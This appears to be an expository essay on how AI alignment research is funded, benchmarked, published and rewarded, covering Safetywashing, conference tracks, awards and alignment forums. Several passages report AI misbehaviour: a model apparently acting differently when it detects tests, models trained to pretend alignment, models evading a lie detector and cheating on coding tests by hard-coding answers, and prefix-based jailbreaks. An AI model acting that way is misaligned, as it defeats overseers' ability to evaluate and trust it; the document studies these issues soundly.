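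Suppose a $100,000 programme leads 100 scientists to spend 1% of their time for 60 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Without any discounting, the benefit is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars. The published estimates were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
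| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a talented PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist. It cost only about $15 per guest and, under the model's assumptions, slightly changed what guests worked on for years afterwards, whereas the funded scientist's extra work stops when the funding ends.

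Nobody had measured these changes, so the modellers asked people involved in the programmes to estimate them, a method they acknowledged wasn't robust. For researchers in the trojan contest, they assumed that average relevance rose from 5.05 to 5.15. One reader who ran the code was surprised to find that the social was estimated to produce about half a QARY per guest, counting anyone who stayed more than five minutes.

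The modellers point out that their results could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. They recommend comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of similar researchers who did not take part. Without that comparison, the number of entries shows that people will compete for safety prizes, but not that they later change fields. The modellers assumed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students in the trojan contest already worked on trojans. The US government had also been running a similar competition since 2019.

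### Which safety benchmarks measure capability?

A benchmark can attract researchers without making AI safer if models score higher on it simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a NeurIPS paper coauthored by Hendrycks, tested how often this happens.

They used 26 chat models and proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and rescaled every test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
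2. They found the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's value on it is its capability score. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. If *n* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are no ties, it is:

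ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models and two capability tests:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2 | 55 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −1 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 0 | 72 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 80 | 1 | 70 | 65 |
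| E | 60 | 90 | 2 | 85 | 30 |

After rescaling, model E is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean on both capability tests. The principal component gives each test a weight of 0.71, so E's capability score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41, or 2. On the ethics quiz, only C and D swap places compared with the capability ranking. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For jailbreaks, the ranks differ by 1, 3, 0, 0 and 4. The squares of these differences add up to 26, and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −30%. A company could therefore raise its score on the ethics quiz by training a more capable model, but would probably need to do something else to make the model resist jailbreaks.

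Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low. Their results included:

| Intended to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 78% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
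| Resistance to jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined were strongly correlated with general capability. Several were correlated with it at least as strongly as the capability tests were with one another, which was 67.5% on average.

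The name of a research area was a poor guide to the result. In adversarial robustness, an older test of misleading sentences had a correlation of 81.5%, while tests using jailbreaks had negative correlations. The choice of metric also mattered. One common measure of calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation because it mixes calibration with accuracy. For example, a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but the Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second.

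Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison. Scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability.

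They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. In their online summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advise researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. The Inverse Scaling Prize was based on the same idea, and its results show why the advice is hard to follow, since a problem that gets worse as today's models grow may improve in the next ones. They acknowledge in the summary that correlations change. TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability in weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern.

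Many of the "low" correlations are also uncertain, because with only 26 models, a correlation of 33% has a 95% confidence interval from about −6% to 64%. A reader of the summary pointed out that correlation ignores the size of the change. If five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but the improvement is too small for any company to advertise.

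Researchers can also use a benchmark that correlates highly with capability to test a safety method on a single model, where capability stays roughly the same. This matters most for scalable oversight, because researchers use the difficult questions in GPQA to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answer those questions, not how well people supervise the models. They reply that rules about proper use rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular. In earlier research on damaged images, for example, researchers proposed metrics that corrected for capability, but later work moved away from them.

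### Can anyone put a score on alignment?

A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows what a good alignment benchmark should measure. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026), an ICML position paper, contrasts alignment with tasks such as recognising birds. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who checks, but whether a model is aligned with a society's values depends on standards that people have to work out together and often dispute. Decades of experience suggest that higher scores on capability benchmarks go with more useful systems, but no one has established the same for alignment scores. If researchers settle too early on measures such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, they may stop looking for better ones.

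Lotfi and colleagues add that important ideas often come from research that looked irrelevant. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors. The thesis did not mention neural networks, and no AI benchmark of the time would have rewarded it.

Supporters of benchmarks can answer that without a shared measure, nobody can tell which approach is working, as was the case in AI's early decades. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks solved that problem. They also discuss the objections that no one can count discoveries that never happened and that all their examples of neglected ideas eventually succeeded. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential.

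A funder can't use the comparison to decide which unmeasured projects to support. Lotfi and colleagues do suggest changes for conferences, such as ranking papers separately by novelty and by benchmark performance, accepting the best from each list, and choosing partly at random among papers of similar quality. These changes would protect some unusual work, but reviewers would still have to judge novelty without a score, and they already disagree a great deal.

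Some safety problems don't depend on disputed values. The organisers of the trojan contest knew which networks contained trojans because they had put them there. Privacy researchers also had a precise definition to work from. Researchers can probably benchmark narrow problems like these without agreeing on what alignment means, but they can't add up the results to measure how aligned a model is.

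### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-defined benchmark can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in Anthropic's alignment tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't detect a test and never when it does. If it detects half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4%. If it detects 90% of them, the rate is 0.8%, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

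More capable models may be better at recognising tests. If so, a benchmark whose scores were independent of capability in 2024 could become correlated with it later, and companies could report the higher scores as progress on safety.

Two of the SafeBench winners address parts of this problem. The Center for AI Safety describes the Situational Awareness Dataset as more than 13,000 questions about what a model knows about itself, including whether it can recognise its own writing. The dataset can show that a model has some of the knowledge it would need to spot a test, but not how it would use that knowledge. Poser consists of 324 pairs of models, in which one model is consistently aligned and the other only pretends to be. Researchers have to identify the deceptive model using only the models' internal computations, so behaving well during the test doesn't help it avoid detection. But Poser's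 deceptive models were deliberately trained to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive by itself might have different internal computations.

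## Alignment at the main conferences: tracks and awards

The Center for AI Safety and its funders offered prizes from outside the conferences. Only conference organisers can name a subject in the call for papers, give it a track or choose a paper on it for a conference award. They have done all three for AI safety since 2020, though often under headings that also cover fairness and privacy.

### Calls for papers

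Researchers who submit a paper to a main conference choose a subject area for it, and the organisers use that choice to find reviewers. If no area fits the paper, it may go to reviewers who know little about its topic.

In 2019 NeurIPS listed fairness among the applications of machine learning, alongside game playing and learning from dialogue. The next year it moved fairness to a new heading, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", with AI safety and privacy as the only other entries. The 2021 call for papers kept the heading and gave AI safety as its first example. By 2023 the heading had become "social and economic aspects", and "safety" was the fifth of six examples, after fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction and privacy (IEEE Information Theory Society, *NeurIPS 2023*). The 2025 call used the same wording.

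NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* doesn't mention safety or alignment. The closest of its 21 topics is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The organisers cut nearly all the examples from the list, including fairness and privacy, so the omission probably doesn't reflect a judgement about safety.

ICML's 2022 *Call for Papers* gave accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples of "trustworthy machine learning". By 2026 ICML had added safety and interpretability. ICLR asked in 2026 for papers on "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", and has repeated the phrase for 2027. But ICLR's submission form has an area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Authors use this area for very different work. One paper submitted there in September 2025 was about training a shared model on data that several parties keep private.

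NeurIPS listed AI safety as a submission category more than two years before ChatGPT's release and before most of the growth in alignment research. The category probably did not cause much of that growth. Few people choose a research topic because it appears on a submission form, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", an early RLHF paper, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, when the conference had no safety category.

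### Counting the papers

These categories are too broad for counting alignment papers. They also miss some, since researchers may submit a paper on reward models under reinforcement learning to get reviewers who know that field.

Counting words has different problems. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) counted 7,896 main-track papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026, 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. They also measured how often some topics came up, and found 272 papers on AI agents at NeurIPS, or 3.4% of the total. A similar search for "alignment" would include papers on matching captions to images, and the many papers that use the word for any kind of post-training.

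The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, and that the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period. The estimate covers the whole of AI, so it is only a rough guide to the main conferences. It also uses a broad definition of safety, so the share that concerns alignment is presumably smaller.

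### A track at AAAI

AAAI went further than the three main conferences by giving alignment its own track. It had run special tracks on "safe and robust" AI in 2023 and "safe, robust and responsible" AI in 2024, and it introduced the alignment track for its conference in Philadelphia in early 2025. Julie Shah of MIT and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chaired that year's programme. Kolter had joined OpenAI's board the previous summer. AAAI repeated the track in Singapore in January 2026, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University as the track's chairs.

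The 2026 call is unusually open about status. AAAI wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Authors had to choose between this track and the main one, and the organisers would not transfer papers between them. Reviewers in the alignment track used four criteria:

- whether the paper addresses a problem central to making AI systems safe, secure and aligned with human values
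- whether it engages with earlier work on alignment
- whether its method or analysis is new
- whether its evaluation is good enough to show that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment

A record score alone satisfies none of these criteria. The second might also have kept some newcomers to interpretability from repeating older work on probes and leaving out obvious comparisons. But it covers only the alignment literature, and the missing comparisons were in papers on language processing. It could also put off a specialist in control theory or economics who has a useful idea but hasn't read much about alignment.

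The proceedings of the 2025 alignment track run to 586 pages, according to AAAI, or about 65 to 73 papers at eight or nine pages each. The main track accepted 3,032 papers that year, so the alignment track was a little over 2% of its size. That is still a substantial number of papers for a subject that had no track of its own two years earlier.

Much of this work need not concern very capable systems. Only two of the eight topics in the 2026 call are clearly about such systems: "scalable oversight and control", and "superintelligence", which covers systems that surpass people in some respects. The others are value alignment, robustness, interpretability, governance, evaluation and public participation. A study of how to consult patients about a hospital's scheduling program would fit under public participation. The track can therefore make the word "alignment" more prestigious without doing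 much for research on controlling systems more capable than their supervisors.

### Awards in 2024 and 2025

Alignment papers have won top awards at the main conferences. In 2024 ICML gave one of its ten best-paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. In the paper's experiments, two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Debate raised the accuracy of judges that were weaker language models from 48% to 76%. The debaters' advantage was access to the story. It is less clear that debate would work as well if their advantage were greater intelligence, which is the case that worries people who study scalable oversight.

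In the same year, the datasets track at NeurIPS gave its best-paper award to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk and colleagues. The dataset records how 1,500 people in 75 countries rated their conversations with 21 language models. The ratings depended on who took part, so a developer who recruits raters from one or two countries will train a model towards those people's tastes.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues, was one of ICLR's three outstanding papers in 2025. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer. If an attacker can make the answer begin with "Sure, here is how", the model often continues as if it had no safety training. They made models harder to attack by training them on answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. The researchers had studied attacks,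 and their result is as specific as those that won awards for security research.

ICML also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. In 2025 the conference gave an award to *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, in which Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty criticise safety researchers for neglecting AI's effect on jobs.

NeurIPS (2025) honoured seven papers, and none was mainly about alignment. One runner-up, by Liu, Liu and Gore, used superposition, an idea from interpretability, to explain why larger language models make fewer errors. It also used a small artificial model that Anthropic researchers had built to study superposition. The paper wasn't about safety, but it shows that researchers outside alignment had found concepts from alignment research useful for their own questions. That is a sign of the field's standing, and counting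 prizes would miss it.

### Awards in 2026

In 2026 only ICML gave a main-track award to alignment research, an honourable mention for a paper by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues. The paper tests a proposal for making models honest by building a lie detector that reads a model's activations and penalising the model whenever it detects a lie. A model trained this way might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

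Earlier experiments had rewarded models directly for harmful output. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more natural task, in which a model writes code and can cheat by hard-coding the answers the tests expect. According to the abstract published by ICML, a model trained against the detector may stay honest or evade it in one of two ways. Its activations may change so that deceptive text no longer sets off the detector, or it may write different text, typically adding an excuse for the cheat.

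The change in activations was a side effect of reinforcement learning, and happened even without a penalty from the detector. This is because the training algorithm receives only a score for each answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely, without calculating which change in the activations would fool the detector. Agarwal and colleagues report that developers can reduce the problem by combining a strong detector penalty with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one used in RLHF.

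The awards committee praised the work as "highly useful" for alignment, but said that talk of a model's honesty and deception "can appear somewhat anthropomorphic". Some reviewers evidently still find the vocabulary of alignment odd, though here the experiments and proofs outweighed that objection.

The position-paper award at ICML went to Ball and Hackemann's *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which criticizes alignment research by matching its current methods to ways governments or companies could misuse them, or already have. A developer who can train a model to refuse questions about making a nerve agent can use the same method to make it refuse questions about a massacre. Better methods make the refusals more reliable in both cases. Ball and Hackemann think the danger is growing because so many people now get their information from AI and because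 politics in many places is becoming more authoritarian.

Censors can block a good deal with a crude filter on forbidden words, but alignment research could help them build a model whose smooth, slightly slanted answers are harder to notice than a filter. Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, who chaired the track, ranked the nominated papers separately and arrived at nearly the same order. They liked that this paper challenges a "comfortable assumption held by some of us that we are a force for good". The award suggests that alignment now matters enough for its side effects to deserve attention, though it is not an endorsement of the field.

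The runner-up for the position-paper award also concerned safety. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues show that deepfake research concentrates on whether viewers can tell that an image is fake. Much of the abuse, however, consists of sexual images of real people made without their consent, and knowing that the images are fake does little to help those people.

ICLR honoured three papers in 2026: a theory of why transformers can express some ideas so briefly, an experiment in which language models lost track of long conversations, and a faster method for one step of a training algorithm (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). The committee's chair, Gautam Kamath, is a leading researcher in privacy, a formerly marginal area whose researchers now help award the prizes.

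NeurIPS (2026) announced its awards on 8 December. The six main-track award papers include three on theory, one on training models to reason and one on estimating where animals live. The closest to safety is a best paper by Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino on comparing how two networks organise information internally. They don't mention alignment as a motive, but NeurIPS scheduled the paper for a session called "Interpretability & Analysis of Neural Networks", so interpretability had a place in the main programme.

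Few papers of any kind win a main-track honour, so one in a year is not clearly a poor result for alignment. The three conferences gave 16 such honours in 2026 and accepted 19,603 main-track papers, or about 1,200 for each honour. If 2% of accepted papers were about safety and awards went to papers at random, safety papers would win 0.3 of the 16 honours on average, with a 28% chance of winning at least one. These awards give no reason to think that committees are biased against alignment, but there are too few of them to rule it out.

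The selection rules may affect which papers win awards. ICML's programme chairs drew candidates from every subject area because reviewers are stricter in some areas than in others. The outstanding-paper committee then read the papers without the authors' names. NeurIPS and ICLR started from area chairs' nominations and high review scores. The ICLR committee considered hiding the authors' names but thought this would be hard to enforce, partly because the conference had already announced its accepted papers. When names are visible, papers from famous laboratories or well-known alignment groups may have an advantage.

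### Do awards predict influence?

*Peer-Selected "Best Papers"* (Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha, 2015) compared best papers at computer science conferences with other papers from the same conferences. About half of the best papers were among the most cited 10%, five times the share expected by chance. Committees therefore tend to choose papers that are later cited heavily, but an award also brings a paper readers, and the comparison can't separate the committee's judgment from the award's effect.

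Best-paper committees are much worse at spotting the papers that matter most. For its 2026 Test of Time Award, ICML considered every paper it had accepted in 2016 and chose one by Mnih and colleagues on asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel. That paper had not won any of the three best-paper awards in 2016. The batch normalisation paper, which won the Test of Time Award in 2025, had not won a best-paper award in 2015. NeurIPS honoured two of its 2014 papers ten years later, one on generative adversarial networks and one on translating one sequence into another, and neither had won a best-paper award in 2014.

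Such misses are likely even if the best-paper awards are well chosen. ICML accepted 322 papers in 2016. If each of its three best papers had been 20 times as likely as any other paper to win the later award, the chance that one of them would win it was still only about 16%. Kamath and colleagues admit that their own process is "inherently subjective", and note that some of the best research is controversial among experts. For alignment, this suggests that an award is decent evidence that a paper is good and will find readers, but that the lack of one is very weak evidence against a paper, particularly if its importance depends on systems that don't exist yet.

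### What happened to language processing

Awards affect far fewer people than the choice of where to submit, which every author has to make. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) studies how that choice has changed in natural language processing (NLP), whose own conferences are the ACL family. Jurgens collected 141,710 papers published between 2010 and 2026, used a language model to identify the 63,132 that were about language, and followed 4,181 established authors.

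Until 2020 these authors placed nearly 80% of their papers at ACL venues, but by 2025 this had fallen to 63%. The share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%, and the share at broad AI conferences such as AAAI fell from 19% to 7%. The proportion of newcomers who published most of their first three papers at machine learning venues rose from 5% among those who started in 2019 to 21% among those who started in 2024. Students whose advisers preferred ACL were more likely to publish there, but the trend remained after accounting for this.

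An author's mix of venues can change because the author takes up new topics or because people start sending papers on the same topics elsewhere. Suppose half of a group's papers are about translation, of which 10% go to machine learning venues, and half are about reasoning, of which 30% do. Overall, 20% of the papers go to machine learning venues. Later, translation falls to a quarter of the papers, still at 10%, while reasoning rises to three quarters, now at 50%, so the overall share is 40%. Jurgens's method calculates each effect with the old figures as the baseline and again with the new ones, then averages the results. It attributes 7.5 percentage points of the rise to the change in topics and 12.5 to the change in where people send papers on each topic.

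In the real data, with broad topic categories, habit accounted for 58% of the rise at machine learning venues and almost all of the fall at AAAI and similar conferences. Changing topics explained most of the fall at ACL, and almost all of it with narrower categories, as authors moved into subjects such as making language models more efficient.

Citations may be one reason for the change of habit. Jurgens matched each NLP paper at a machine learning venue with the three most similar ACL papers of the same year. The papers at machine learning venues received about 75% more citations, and 118% more when the comparison was between papers by the same author.

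The comparison within authors rules out the explanation that famous people simply prefer NeurIPS, but people may still send their best work there, since two papers on the same subject can differ greatly in quality. Jurgens therefore does not claim that moving a paper would raise its citations. The most cited quarter of authors reduced their share at ACL by 8.4 percentage points less than the least cited quarter, which doesn't fit a simple account of authors chasing prestige. The most cited authors may already have had the recognition that others hoped to gain at the main conferences.

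ACL also accepted many papers at a lower rank through "Findings", which it created in 2020 for sound papers that did not make the main programme. From 2015–2020 to 2021–2026, the average author's share in ACL's main tracks fell by 19.2 percentage points, while the share in Findings rose by 14.8.

AAAI is among the conferences that language researchers have been leaving, which matters for its alignment track. A student with a good paper on reward models can send it to that track, where reviewers are asked to care about alignment, or to ICML, where it may attract more readers and will count for more with a hiring committee. If alignment authors behave like language researchers, many will choose ICML, and the track will have trouble attracting the papers that could raise its standing. Alignment also lacks the decades of conferences and thousands of loyal authors that language processing had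 when its researchers began leaving.

### What researchers think of alignment

Machine learning researchers have thought for some time that alignment is important. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell that a system given an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme. Of these, 54% considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 39% in a similar survey in 2016, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.

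But respondents did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on than other problems at the time. A researcher who holds all three views will take the problem seriously but leave it to others. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and the survey predates most of the systems in use now, so it is better evidence of how opinion was changing than of what researchers think today.

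*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, suggests that concern has spread further than knowledge of the research. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the field's oldest arguments, which holds that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading about alignment makes people worry, or because worried people read more about it. Either way, many potential reviewers of alignment papers would agree that the subject matters without knowing what earlier researchers had tried.

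## Forums, separate meetings and the Alignment Journal

Researchers posted much of the early work on alignment on web forums instead of submitting it to conferences. The main one for technical work is the Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018 as a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Its founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to review work faster and more thoroughly, and to help newcomers learn the subject (reproduced on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists).

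The Alignment Forum grants status through membership. Transformer reports that new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. Moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A computer science department's hiring committee can't easily tell what membership is worth, so a reputation earned on the forum is hard to use elsewhere.

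### Why researchers didn't write papers

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Many alignment researchers also thought they had little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to reach a decision. Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years would spend an eighth of that time waiting, or a quarter if the first conference rejects the paper and the second accepts it.

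*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), a LessWrong post, retells a few conversations in which Krueger urged safety researchers outside universities and large AI companies to submit to machine learning conferences. The researchers replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger answered that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that people who can't write conference papers can learn or hire help. Krueger concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders can follow.

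The post also suggests a more cynical explanation. If researchers don't publish, newcomers have to approach them to work on the topic, and a more skilled competitor is less likely to prove them wrong. One commenter thought this far-fetched, since anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free, and blamed the tedium of academic publishing instead. Krueger replied that the incentive could matter even if nobody was consciously acting on it.

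Another commenter, who works on alignment and neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed papers on that work, objected to the advice itself. They argued that for some projects, aiming for a conference would halve the research that gets done or steer people towards the wrong questions. They said climate modellers should spend most of their time talking to other climate modellers in their own jargon, and that the same is true of alignment researchers.

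The best answer in the discussion was that publication is a public good. Suppose a paper takes 100 hours to write up properly, the feedback saves its author 20 hours, and the paper saves each of 50 other researchers 4 hours of rediscovering the result. The author loses 80 hours, but the field as a whole gains a net 120. An author who considers only their own time will stay on the forum. The person who made this argument added that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that the work duplicates something they hadn't read.

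Outsiders had trouble understanding the forum posts. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a machine learning researcher who disliked academic style still found LessWrong posts harder to understand than papers. Another commenter had shown some posts to people in machine learning, one of whom replied, "I can't even say it is wrong". Several people recommended arXiv as a compromise. A preprint takes less effort than a conference paper and reaches academics in a form they recognise, but it doesn't have to go through peer review.

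### Is the field too closed?

Transformer's article makes the fullest case against this arrangement. The people who fund, do and judge safety research often share offices, friends and homes in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, so a few ideas can dominate without much outside scrutiny.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues reached a similar view by studying four parts of the community: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might join a campus reading group, take a job at an AI company because of it, and keep reading the same forums at work. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's assumptions with them.

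This explains how beliefs spread but doesn't show that they are mistaken. In every science, researchers train new members and judge one another's work. The complaint is stronger if people with relevant expertise never see the research, or see it but can't get others to consider their views.

Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, raises a more specific worry. In the 1970s several teams reported that apes had learned sign language. Then Herbert Terrace, who had led one of these projects, reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and concluded that it had mostly been imitating its teachers. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that researchers studying scheming could make a similar mistake. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that "a small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the papers claiming to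 find such behaviour, and that these authors already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon. People who are worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

The comparison with ape-language research is a good argument for controls and sceptical readers, but a weaker one for conferences. Those researchers published in *Science* and other leading journals, and peer review didn't stop them from fooling themselves.

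Defenders of the forums emphasize the weakness of conference review. Transformer notes that ICML had to extend its ethics policy to condemn reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. Forum comments arrive within hours or days and are public, whereas most of what journal reviewers write stays private. Forums also suit frank reports of failure, such as DeepMind's on sparse autoencoders. But researchers at AI companies often have less freedom to write frankly. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts, mostly to judge how they would look.

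The field may also be opening up. One reader of Transformer replied, without giving a source, that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference. The reader added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve academics, including a conference in November 2025. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

Forum review is fast, but forums don't assign reviewers, so a popular post may attract several experts while a long proof by an unknown author attracts none. Conferences assign someone to every paper, though often not someone who knows the subject.

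### Meetings between the two groups

FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, tries to bring the groups together in person. Its *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026 followed others in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. The last four cities each hosted a main conference between 2023 and 2025, which presumably made it easier for machine learning researchers to attend. The workshops gather senior people from industry, universities and government to discuss the risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Speakers in London included Hobbhahn, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. The programme committee included a professor, a company researcher and the heads of two non-profits.

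Conversations at the London meeting were off the record unless a speaker chose otherwise, so a professor could admit to being worried about AI, or unimpressed by alignment research, without being quoted. But students can't list a private conversation on their CVs, and people who weren't there can't check or cite what was said.

ILIAD, which supports mathematical research on alignment, runs a conference series and published proceedings for its 2025 meeting, called ODYSSEY. It used the proceedings to test two unusual ideas, paying reviewers and publishing their assessments. Its organisers are now helping to launch a journal based on both ideas.

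### Paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal is meant to offer alignment research the prestige of a conference, the speed of a forum and the thoroughness of a good journal. Its founders chose a journal because they want to publish all year and to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, who wouldn't be in a conference's usual pool. Conference deadlines make people work quickly, and the founders hope to achieve the same with money.

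They published a trial fee schedule, which compares with ODYSSEY's as follows:

| | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fee | $200 for a useful review | $100, plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | Another $200 | Basic fee doubled |
| Early review | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the public summary | $100 | $300 |
| Reviewing cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

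For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is $100 + 20 × $20 = $500. A reviewer who sends an ordinary report after three weeks gets $500 + $100 = $600. One who sends an excellent report after two weeks and also writes the summary gets 2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

The founders consider $3,000 a paper reasonable for reviewing because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries. Reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. A large conference would find it much harder to pay this much. At $3,000 a paper, reviewing ICLR's 11,663 submissions in 2025 would have cost about $35 million.

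Paying reviewers has its own problems, most of which the founders list. Reviewers may quarrel over whether their report was excellent, or suspect that editors reward favourable reviews or their friends. Academics elsewhere may think the scheme lets researchers pocket charitable money. Some of the people the journal most needs, including many government scientists and foreign students on education visas, can't accept a fee. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, which is a weaker incentive. The founders say they will change or drop the payments if they do harm.

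ODYSSEY doesn't show whether paying reviewers works, because all of them were offered money and there was no unpaid group to compare them with. They sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the meeting, when the deadline had passed. When the founders described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of it.

### What the reviewers tell readers

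Peer reviewers may spend days on a paper, but readers usually learn only that it was accepted. For each paper that the Alignment Journal accepts, one reviewer writes a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own. It describes the paper's contributions, its weaknesses and who should read it. Reviewers may sign it or stay anonymous. Authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't find acceptable wording.

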